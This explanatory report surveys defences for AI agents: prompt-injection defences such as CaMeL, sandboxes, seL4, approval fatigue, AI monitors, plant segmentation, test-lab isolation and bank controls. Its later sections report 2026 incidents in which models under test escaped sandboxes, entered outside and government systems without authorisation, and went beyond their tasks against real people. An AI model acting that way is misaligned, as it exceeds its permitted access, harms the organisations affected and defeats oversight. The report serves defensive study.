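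The same researchers found that planning before reading is normally enough, without any policy, to defeat the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations in their banking tests, which pair each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks. In those 97, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. Security depends on tracking where values came from only in the other 47. A company whose agent mostly reads and summarises could therefore get much of the benefit without strict policies, but one whose agent makes payments could not.

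Some of the loss may shrink as models improve. The planner has to predict the form of each tool's output when it writes its program, and better models write such programs more reliably. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss with no policies switched on, using a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

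CaMeL also costs more to run. Companies usually pay for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence, which would nearly triple the bill.

### What CaMeL does not stop

AgentDojo's original attacks are now too easy to show much about current models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, without any outside defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against assuming that it would resist other attacks as well, because in large-scale red-team testing, attackers who adapted to each model had broken every leading model tested. A perfect score for CaMeL on AgentDojo's original attacks therefore shows little about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

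Newer tests separate the defences better. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds new cases to AgentDojo, on which 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence. CaMeL cut that to 2.5 per cent but scored only 27.5 per cent for usefulness, while PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5 per cent and scored 90 per cent. These rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, as they would be in a test with 40 cases, so the security gap between the two defences may be only two attacks. On these figures, an organisation that can easily reverse its agent's mistakes might reasonably prefer PromptArmor.

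Attacks that falsify the data an agent uses, without giving it any instructions, are harder to stop. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded in 49.1 per cent of cases with no defence, in 23.1 per cent against CaMeL's normal mode and in none against its strict mode. A widely used prompt-injection filter detected none of the 108 falsified inputs, probably because they contained nothing that looked like an instruction.

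The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and again left the policies off. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Every remaining success involved outside text that lost its "untrusted" mark when one agent handed work to another. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. The change reduced usefulness by only another 3.2 percentage points on average in their test of professional tasks.

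Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter that let secret information escape its tracking. They built a replacement whose tracking rules come with a computer-checked proof. The replacement lets a plan explicitly approve the use of a particular piece of outside data, and it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from cannot prevent this attack, because the user has chosen to trust the file.

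### Processes, containers and virtual machines

CaMeL's policies are only as reliable as the software that runs them. An attacker who runs their own code on the same computer, with all of the agent's access, can bypass the interpreter. Lower-level isolation restricts any program running in the agent's place, whatever that program tries to do. Power plants apply the same principle when they divide their networks into zones, as do banks when they limit their agents' access.

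Most of these boundaries depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined the software around the model in 70 publicly available agent projects and recorded which boundary each one used:

| Boundary | How it works | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent's tools run with all the access of the program that started them | 17% |
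| Separate process | The kernel gives the tool its own memory, but the tool may still reach the user's files and network | 45% |
| Container | The tool gets its own view of files and network but shares the computer's kernel | 31% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | The tool runs in a restricted format and can use only the functions it has been given | 7% |

Wei did not count virtual machines separately. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program that takes control of that system's kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

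By this count, 62 per cent of the projects had no boundary or only a separate process. Forty per cent kept no record of security events, so their users would struggle to find out afterwards what an agent had done. The survey describes the projects as they stood in March 2026 and gives a hobby project the same weight as one with millions of users. AI tools helped read the code, and human researchers rechecked 15 projects. The two sets of codings initially agreed on 94 per cent of entries.

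Popular agents can also have weak boundaries. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant, and three similar agents. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also ran their file access controls at the same level of privilege as the code that processed the input, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the controls. OpenClaw, the most popular of the four, had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities within about six months of its release. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of these weaknesses, although some features of such agents are insecure by design.

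An organisation has to check what its sandbox covers. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a built-in sandbox that restricts the commands the agent runs on the command line. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's file tools and its connections to outside services run outside this sandbox. To confine those as well, a user has to put the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine. Even then, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read.

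A sandbox also has much less information than CaMeL about the actions it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, a prompt injection can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL could block that message because of where its contents came from. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach if its software is compromised, while CaMeL limits how the agent can use the tools it legitimately has.

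### A kernel with a mathematical proof

Containers and virtual machines depend on large amounts of code that nobody has proved correct. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the software meant to confine them. Alhindi therefore tried running agents on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that its developers have proved correct for certain configurations.

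On seL4, a program can act only through capabilities. A capability is a reference to something, such as a region of memory or a connection to another program, together with the right to use it in a particular way. Programs cannot forge capabilities, so a program without one for the payment tool cannot call it, regardless of which user started the program or what instructions it received from a language model.

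The proof, which a computer has checked step by step, covers three things:

- The kernel's code does what its formal specification describes.
- A program can change only what its capabilities allow it to change.
- A program can learn only what its capabilities allow it to read.

The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and the system has started up correctly. It does not cover timing channels, in which one program infers secrets from how long another takes. It also does not cover the tools, the language model or the file that lists each agent's permissions. If that file gives an agent access to the wrong tool, the kernel will allow that access.

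Alhindi's prototype was not a verified system. It used a version of the kernel and an emulated processor that the proof does not cover, and the conversations with the language model passed through an ordinary computer outside seL4.

The experiment used AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, and ran each three times. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model. One configuration gave the agent capabilities for every function, while the other followed the principle of least privilege and gave it only those the user's task required.

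| | Every function | Only the functions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker controlled the agent's code | over 99% | 27% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

With AgentDojo running on an ordinary computer, 52 per cent of attacks succeeded. Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference until Alhindi also restricted the agent's functions, so the improvement to 7 per cent was due to least privilege. An ordinary filter on the agent's tool calls would probably have achieved something similar, because none of the benchmark's attacks tried to break the filter. The proof behind seL4 becomes valuable when an attacker does try.

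Alhindi describes the drop in completed tasks as not significant. This is correct in the statistical sense, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. The security figure is also a best case, because the permissions came from AgentDojo's own reference solution to each task. A company setting up an agent in advance would have to guess which functions its users will need and would probably grant more permissions.

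Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task required. About half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. The kernel can check whether an agent may call that function, but not whether the recipient is the right one. CaMeL's policies do check the recipient, and Alhindi suggests adding similar checks on top of seL4.

A second experiment resembled the invoice example above. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's bills, with separate agents for reading email, checking invoices, approving payments and making them. No single agent could read outside text, see private data and also take actions. But the agents passed text to one another, so a supplier's email could influence agents that had the other two abilities. Alhindi found this path before running the system, by analysing the list of permissions that the kernel enforces.

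In 40 runs with a malicious email, the team changed a supplier's bank details seven times. No money went to the attacker during these runs, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no bank details changed. This fix didn't require a better model or kernel, but it works only where a few fixed fields are enough. It would not work for an agent that answers customers' complaints, because that agent has to read what the customers wrote.

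### Asking a person to approve each action

The most common alternative to isolation is human review of each action. A reviewer can notice warning signs that no permission list covers, such as a supplier asking for payment abroad for the first time. But an agent may request approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and almost all of the requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, but many seem to want to avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about command-line actions.

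Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers to measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Approval fatigue seems to explain part of this result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

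The testers may have been less careful than usual because mistakes in the artificial environment could not damage their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used the study to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check. Even so, real catch rates would have to be several times higher than in the study before approval requests could serve as the main protection against a dangerous command.

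The automated check uses AI, rather than a human reviewer, to judge each action before it runs, and it blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It is not a hard limit, because the AI can misjudge an action. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked the check for two weeks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

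Judging by Anthropic's figures, adding a person to the automated check would stop few additional commands. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of those, or 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands, so they tended to miss the same ones as the check. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

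Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. These figures are closer to evidence of real outcomes than the test results are. But users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their projects may account for part of the gap. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag, and an AI model graded the harm.

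Isolation makes many approval requests unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced them by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. InfoQ (2025) covered the feature's release that November. The sandbox lets the agent work freely in one directory and connect only to approved servers, and it prompts the user only when the agent tries to go further. Both restrictions are necessary because a compromised agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with access to all files could alter the system to escape the network restriction.

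A reduction of 84 per cent would cut 100 requests in a session to 16. If people's attention depends mainly on how many requests they have already seen, their catch rate would stay near 17 per cent instead of falling to the 5 per cent seen in long sessions. No published test has measured whether this happens. Even 17 per cent is low, so most of the safety gain would have to come from the sandbox itself. The 84 per cent figure measures only the reduction in interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented.

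Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs. CaMeL's policies need similar upkeep. If isolation is too restrictive, users may be tempted to switch it off, as many have done with approval requests.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than any danger, but they show that users read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. CaMeL could make such reviews more informative, since it can question a payment that uses a doubtful value and tell the user that the account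 number came from an email. The CaMeL paper nevertheless lists user fatigue among its unsolved problems, because a strict policy can also produce too many of these questions.

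## Power, water and test networks: official guidance on separating AI

When an office agent makes a mistake, somebody can often restore the data or recover the payment. The computers that open a dam's gates or add chlorine to a city's water control physical equipment, so a wrong command can injure people before anyone notices it. Engineers call these systems operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. Engineers were separating the two long before the recent growth of AI, so official advice on AI in plants mostly extends that practice.

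The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with seven partner agencies for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks. According to its disclaimer, all the actions it describes are voluntary and it does not override existing law. Companies that sell security products to plants, including Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it.

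The agencies advise operators to check whether an established tool would do the job before adopting AI. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets its success criteria beforehand, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The risk they list for this use is that the company replaces equipment too early, which wastes money but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

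They are much more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise limiting such control unless a human is in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, since a model may invent a plausible but false reading or instruction.

### Network zones and the buffer between office and plant

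A firewall between two parts of a network lets through only the connections on its list. Plant engineers use firewalls to divide a site into zones, so that someone who takes over a computer in one zone cannot automatically reach the next. The agencies describe the zones with the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that numbers them from the machinery upwards:

| Level | What runs there | Uses of AI the agencies describe |
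|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Sensors, valves and the controllers that operate them | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help keep a machine in a safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and the control of a single process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, often working on data exported from the plant |

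The office and the plant still have to exchange some data. Operators commonly place a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, between them and allow no connection to pass straight through it. The plant copies its readings to a server in the buffer, and the office collects them there. An engineer who wants to work on the plant from outside must first log in to a tightly secured computer in the buffer. CISA and its partners want any new connection for an AI system to go through this existing route.

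Some suppliers now sell industrial devices with built-in AI that needs an internet connection, which may create a path around the buffer. The agencies therefore advise buyers to ask whether a device can work without constant access to the supplier's servers, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

### One-way links

An AI system that fetches data from a plant needs a way into the plant's network that stays open, and an intruder who takes over the AI can use it too. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends its data out, which lets the firewall refuse every connection that starts outside.

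An ordinary network connection carries replies in both directions, whichever side started it. A data diode physically removes the return path. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault or stolen password can make the link carry a command back to the plant.

In an invented waterworks, a warning about a worn pump might travel like this:

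1. A sensor measures the pump's vibration, and the site's database stores the reading.
2. The plant sends a copy through the diode to a server in the buffer network.
3. An AI system in the office reads the copy and predicts that a bearing will fail within a month.
4. A technician receives the prediction, checks the pump with a handheld meter and decides whether to replace the bearing.

A one-way link prevents the AI from stopping the pump, but a technician can still stop it on the AI's bad advice. Catching that advice depends on human review, with all its weaknesses. The handheld meter strengthens the review because its reading does not depend on the AI. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs this way, using separate sensors or their own senses.

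One-way links have drawbacks. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add codes that reveal missing data. Software updates and remote repairs need another route, which must also be guarded. The link also does not keep data secret, because the data flows outwards. Network diagrams and safety documents remain valuable to an attacker for years, and the agencies advise protecting them separately. An AI system meant to adjust the pump itself cannot work behind an outward-only link.

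### Falling back to manual control

CISA and its partners want any process that uses AI to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They recommend that operators set thresholds in advance, so that the plant stops using the AI when its outputs fall below a required standard. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

Manual control limited the damage from an attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015. Intruders used the grid companies' own control systems to cut power to about 225,000 customers, but crews drove to the substations and restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. This was possible because the equipment still had manual switches and enough people knew how to use them. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode such skills. A plant that has not run without its AI for years may be unable to switch to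 manual control, even if its plans call for it.

### Runtime assurance

Some processes move too fast for a person to take over, or need a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's attention. Runtime assurance provides this guarantee by pairing two controllers. A complex controller, which may be an AI, runs the process in normal conditions. A simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, only has to bring the process to a safe state. A monitor switches to the simple controller while the process can still be made safe.

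The simple controller must take over from the AI early enough to keep the system within its limit. In this illustration, an AI controls the flow of water into a tank whose level must stay below 9 m. With the inlet valve open, the level rises 0.2 m a minute, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. The water can therefore rise another 0.4 m after the simple controller orders the valve to close, so the controller must take over at 8.6 m at the latest. A monitor that switched control only at 9 m would let the water reach 9.4 m.

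This assumes that water keeps flowing at the full rate until the valve has shut. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the level would rise only 0.2 m, which leaves a small margin. Other delays and errors use that margin up. If $H$ is the limit, $r$ the fastest possible rise, $t_v$ the closing time of the valve, $t_c$ the time between measurements and $e$ the largest error of the level sensor, the takeover level is

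$$h = H - r\,(t_v + t_c) - e$$

With a measurement every 30 seconds and a sensor that may read 0.05 m too low, the takeover level falls to 8.45 m. The time between checks matters for the same reason as it does with a trading limit.

The guarantee holds only if conditions are no worse than the assumed worst case. If a storm makes the tank fill at 0.3 m a minute and the simple controller takes over at 8.6 m, the level can reach 9.2 m even though the monitor and the valve both work as designed. Engineers can protect against this by assuming a faster rise and switching earlier, but then the AI can use less of the tank, and the simple controller interrupts normal operation more often.

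This design suits AI because engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI itself. They verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, which are all small enough to analyse. These parts need their own sensor, because one false reading could otherwise mislead both the AI and the monitor. They also have to sit behind a boundary that the AI cannot cross. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, but the attack showed that a safety system connected to other networks can become a target.

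### Evidence from aviation

The best field evidence for automatic takeover comes from a system that supervises human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16s in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and calculates the last moment at which a standard recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot has not acted by then, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 in Arizona after the student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn.

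The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Such evidence of outcomes is rare for any of the safeguards, and it is convincing without a large trial because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. Some of the other cases are less certain, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time. To avoid unnecessary takeovers, which pilots would have resented, the designers made the system wait until a pilot who intended to recover would normally have started to do so.

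Automatic intervention has also led to disaster in aviation. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights, the crews could not overcome it, and 346 people died. Boeing then changed the function to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. A runtime assurance monitor that relied on a single faulty sensor could similarly take control from an AI that was working properly, although the 737 MAX function was not itself a form of runtime assurance.

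How far the F-16 result applies to AI in power and water plants depends on how well engineers can define the safe range. This is fairly easy for an aircraft, because the terrain is fixed and mapped and engineers understand well how the aircraft climbs. It is easier still for a water tank, but harder for a regional power grid, which has thousands of interacting parts. A grid state that is safe on a mild evening may not be safe in a heatwave. For an AI agent that writes and runs its own software, nobody has a measure of safety equivalent to an aircraft's height above ground.

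### Test networks for AI agents

Organisations that test an agent's hacking ability also need strong boundaries, because they often switch off the model's built-in safeguards to see what it can do. Some of these boundaries failed in 2026, and models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident. OpenAI paused some of its work and then introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic paused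 its cyber tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and added a monitor that can stop a test in progress.

In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The advice is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI for cyber attack or defence, but also for the technical teams who run them. It focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or in which the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover systems in everyday use, so a power company would need the December 2025 guidance for its plant and the Australian advice for its test laboratory.

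The agency recommends that testers:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- give it few permissions, and credentials that expire soon and that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate the systems involved;
- repair the weaknesses that tests and incidents reveal.

It also cautions against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards, neither of which is a hard limit.

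Separate networks offer less protection if the same password works on both sides. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated its security manual to recommend that each application have its own credentials, with different ones for test and live systems. An AI agent that obtains a test password then cannot use it on the live system or in other applications.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out more detailed practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and connect only to the model. The testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. The testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent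 with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes beyond the agreed limits.

Some tests need internet access, so they cannot be completely isolated. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents access for a cyber test, and the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing.

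The Australian advice is guidance from a security agency, not a regulation. Anthropic's practices may have more force, because a tester that refuses them can lose access to the models. Governments are considering firmer rules, at least for reporting. In June 2026 OpenAI's models entered an Australian government portal for health statistics without authorisation. They did not access individual medical records, but officials did not learn of the breach for almost three months (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

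### Does segmentation limit damage?

The case for segmentation rests mostly on engineering logic and individual incidents. No trial is needed to show that a data diode with no return path cannot carry a command back. It is harder to tell whether segmented organisations suffer less harm overall. A boundary that works produces no incident to report, and companies that segment their networks well probably also install updates promptly and train their staff, which would distort a simple comparison of losses. CISA and its partners give reasons for their advice but do not estimate how much harm it prevents.

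The incidents are mixed evidence for separation. In Ukraine the intruders started in the office networks and worked their way to the control systems, so whatever separation existed was not enough. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. They are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. Separation may have protected the equipment, but to keep fuel flowing during the attack, the company would have needed enough confidence in the boundary and enough independence from its office systems.

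Faulty boundaries seem to be common in industry. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported problems with network segmentation in 77 per cent of its client assessments in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2022. Its clients are not a random sample, and a "problem" can be anything from a missing firewall to one careless rule. The fall may reflect different clients as much as better networks.

The available figures for AI test environments count incidents rather than misconfigurations. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review found three incidents spanning six of 141,006 test runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but the share of runs in which the boundary was open could be far higher. For example, if a tester builds 100 environments, leaves one open by mistake and uses each for 1,000 runs, 1 per cent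 of the environments are misconfigured. If the model uses the opening in only six of the 1,000 exposed runs, the incident rate across all 100,000 runs is 0.006 per cent.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete because it missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, had an AI examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. One misconfiguration in a shared test set-up can therefore expose every run that uses it.

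Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes also found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. Anthropic does not give the exact number. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems that included misconfiguration. That total also covers broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat, so the share with an open boundary is unknown. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

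Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer helps most if the same mistake cannot disable both. For example, a monitor that reads its list of permitted addresses from the same faulty file as the firewall would approve the connections that the firewall wrongly allows. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test would reveal the mistake, because this check does not rely on the file.

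## Bank AI agents kept apart from core systems

The 2026 breaches, in which AI models under test got into other organisations' systems, prompted banks to re-examine their own AI agents. In November, Reuters, citing unnamed people in banking and industry, reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on agents they had built themselves (BNN Bloomberg, *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026). Several banks had set up internal teams to study how the models escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. Another version of the report, The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), said no bank had suffered such an incident.

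Banks first dealt with agents from outside. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted agents were getting into customers' accounts, and that Bank of America, JPMorgan and other banks were rushing to contain the risks. A bank can try to block outside agents altogether, but its own agents need some access to do their jobs, so it has to decide how much to give them.

### Which failure each measure addresses

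Reuters's sources described the measures only in outline, but ordinary security practice explains how most of them would work.

Separating AI agents from critical systems keeps a fault in a minor task from reaching the systems that hold accounts and move money. An agent that drafts replies to customers may need a customer's balance, but the bank can give it a read-only copy. An outsider who takes over the agent still cannot use it to change the balance. Four people described this measure to Reuters, more than described any other.

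**Narrower credentials** limit what an agent can do inside the systems it can access. Banks are adding agents to the programmes that manage employees' access, so that each agent has defined permissions. They are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. An agent that found a manager's password in an old email would gain the manager's permissions, and its actions would be recorded as the manager's.

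If a separate program stores the password and logs in for the agent, the language model never receives the password and so cannot leak it. Investigators also need activity records that the agent cannot alter, so that they can find out what happened after a harmful action and repair the damage, though these records do not prevent the action.

**Time limits** are meant to stop agents that keep acting after something has gone wrong. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, points out that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, and that the problems can compound if it keeps acting. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute could still take 600 within a half-hour limit, so banks are also limiting how much work an agent can do. A cap of 100 actions would stop the same agent after five minutes. Neither limit would prevent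 a single very large mistaken payment. Preventing that requires a cap on value, like those in automated trading.

**Isolated test environments** address the failure behind the 2026 breaches. Banks are keeping their tests apart from the systems they use for daily business.

**Plans for working without an agent** make it practical to switch it off. Banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created, since a task it scheduled earlier might otherwise keep running. The News International adds that they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Suppose an agent sorts 8,000 fraud alerts a day and staff can handle only 2,000. If the agent is switched off, the backlog grows by 6,000 alerts a day, so a manager with unclear evidence of a fault may wait too long to do it.

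Only one of Reuters's sources described the time limits, the protection of passwords and records, and the backup plans, so it is unclear how common these measures are. Some of the access controls existed before 2026, and banks have since tested or extended them.

### Validation and effective challenge

Banks already had a way to check the statistical models they use to set credit limits or estimate losses. In independent validation, people who did not build a model examine whether its theory and data suit its purpose, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If defaults were independent of one another, chance would rarely push the number above about 230, so the validator would have to find out whether the economy had worsened or the model was wrong.

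US guidance from 2011 based this work on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. These people need expertise, enough independence to criticise the model, and enough influence that the business cannot ignore their objections.

Validation, like other ordinary testing, does not replace red-team testing. A model can pass validation and still be easy to deceive, or resist every attempted deception and still predict defaults badly. The two kinds of testing partly overlap when a validator deliberately tests extreme cases.

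Validation is harder to apply to agents. A credit model produces a number that the bank can later compare with whether the borrower defaulted. An agent handling a complaint takes a series of actions. More than one course of action may be acceptable, and there may be no later event that shows whether the agent chose well. Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at a US bank regulator, told Reuters that after release, agents can also behave in ways that testing and validation did not identify. He said banks were therefore putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents in use.

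### The guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance: the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

The new guidance keeps the main elements of validation, including checks of a model's conceptual soundness and analysis of its outcomes. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI.

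The regulators' stated reason is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) takes this to mean that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast. Rules written for statistical models also fit language models badly. Even a critical opinion essay in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them.

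The essay objects that the regulators removed the old framework without replacing it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, each acts on the previous one's output, so an error can pass through systems with different owners, and nobody may be responsible for the whole chain.

Banks must still control their agents despite the exclusion. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on tools outside the guidance. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But KPMG notes that they can still criticise a bank when inadequate risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that loses customers' money through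 a badly controlled agent therefore still has to answer to its supervisor. The critics' point is stronger before a loss, when the bank and its examiner have no agreed standard for judging the controls.

### What supervisors did next

In April the three regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, regulators were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

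The OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. It is titled *Super Intelligence*, a term the OCC now uses, following an executive order, for AI in general, including much simpler systems. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out.

OCC (2026) bases the strength of a bank's controls more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can look at what an agent may do, who is accountable for it, and how the bank would contain a failure and keep operating.

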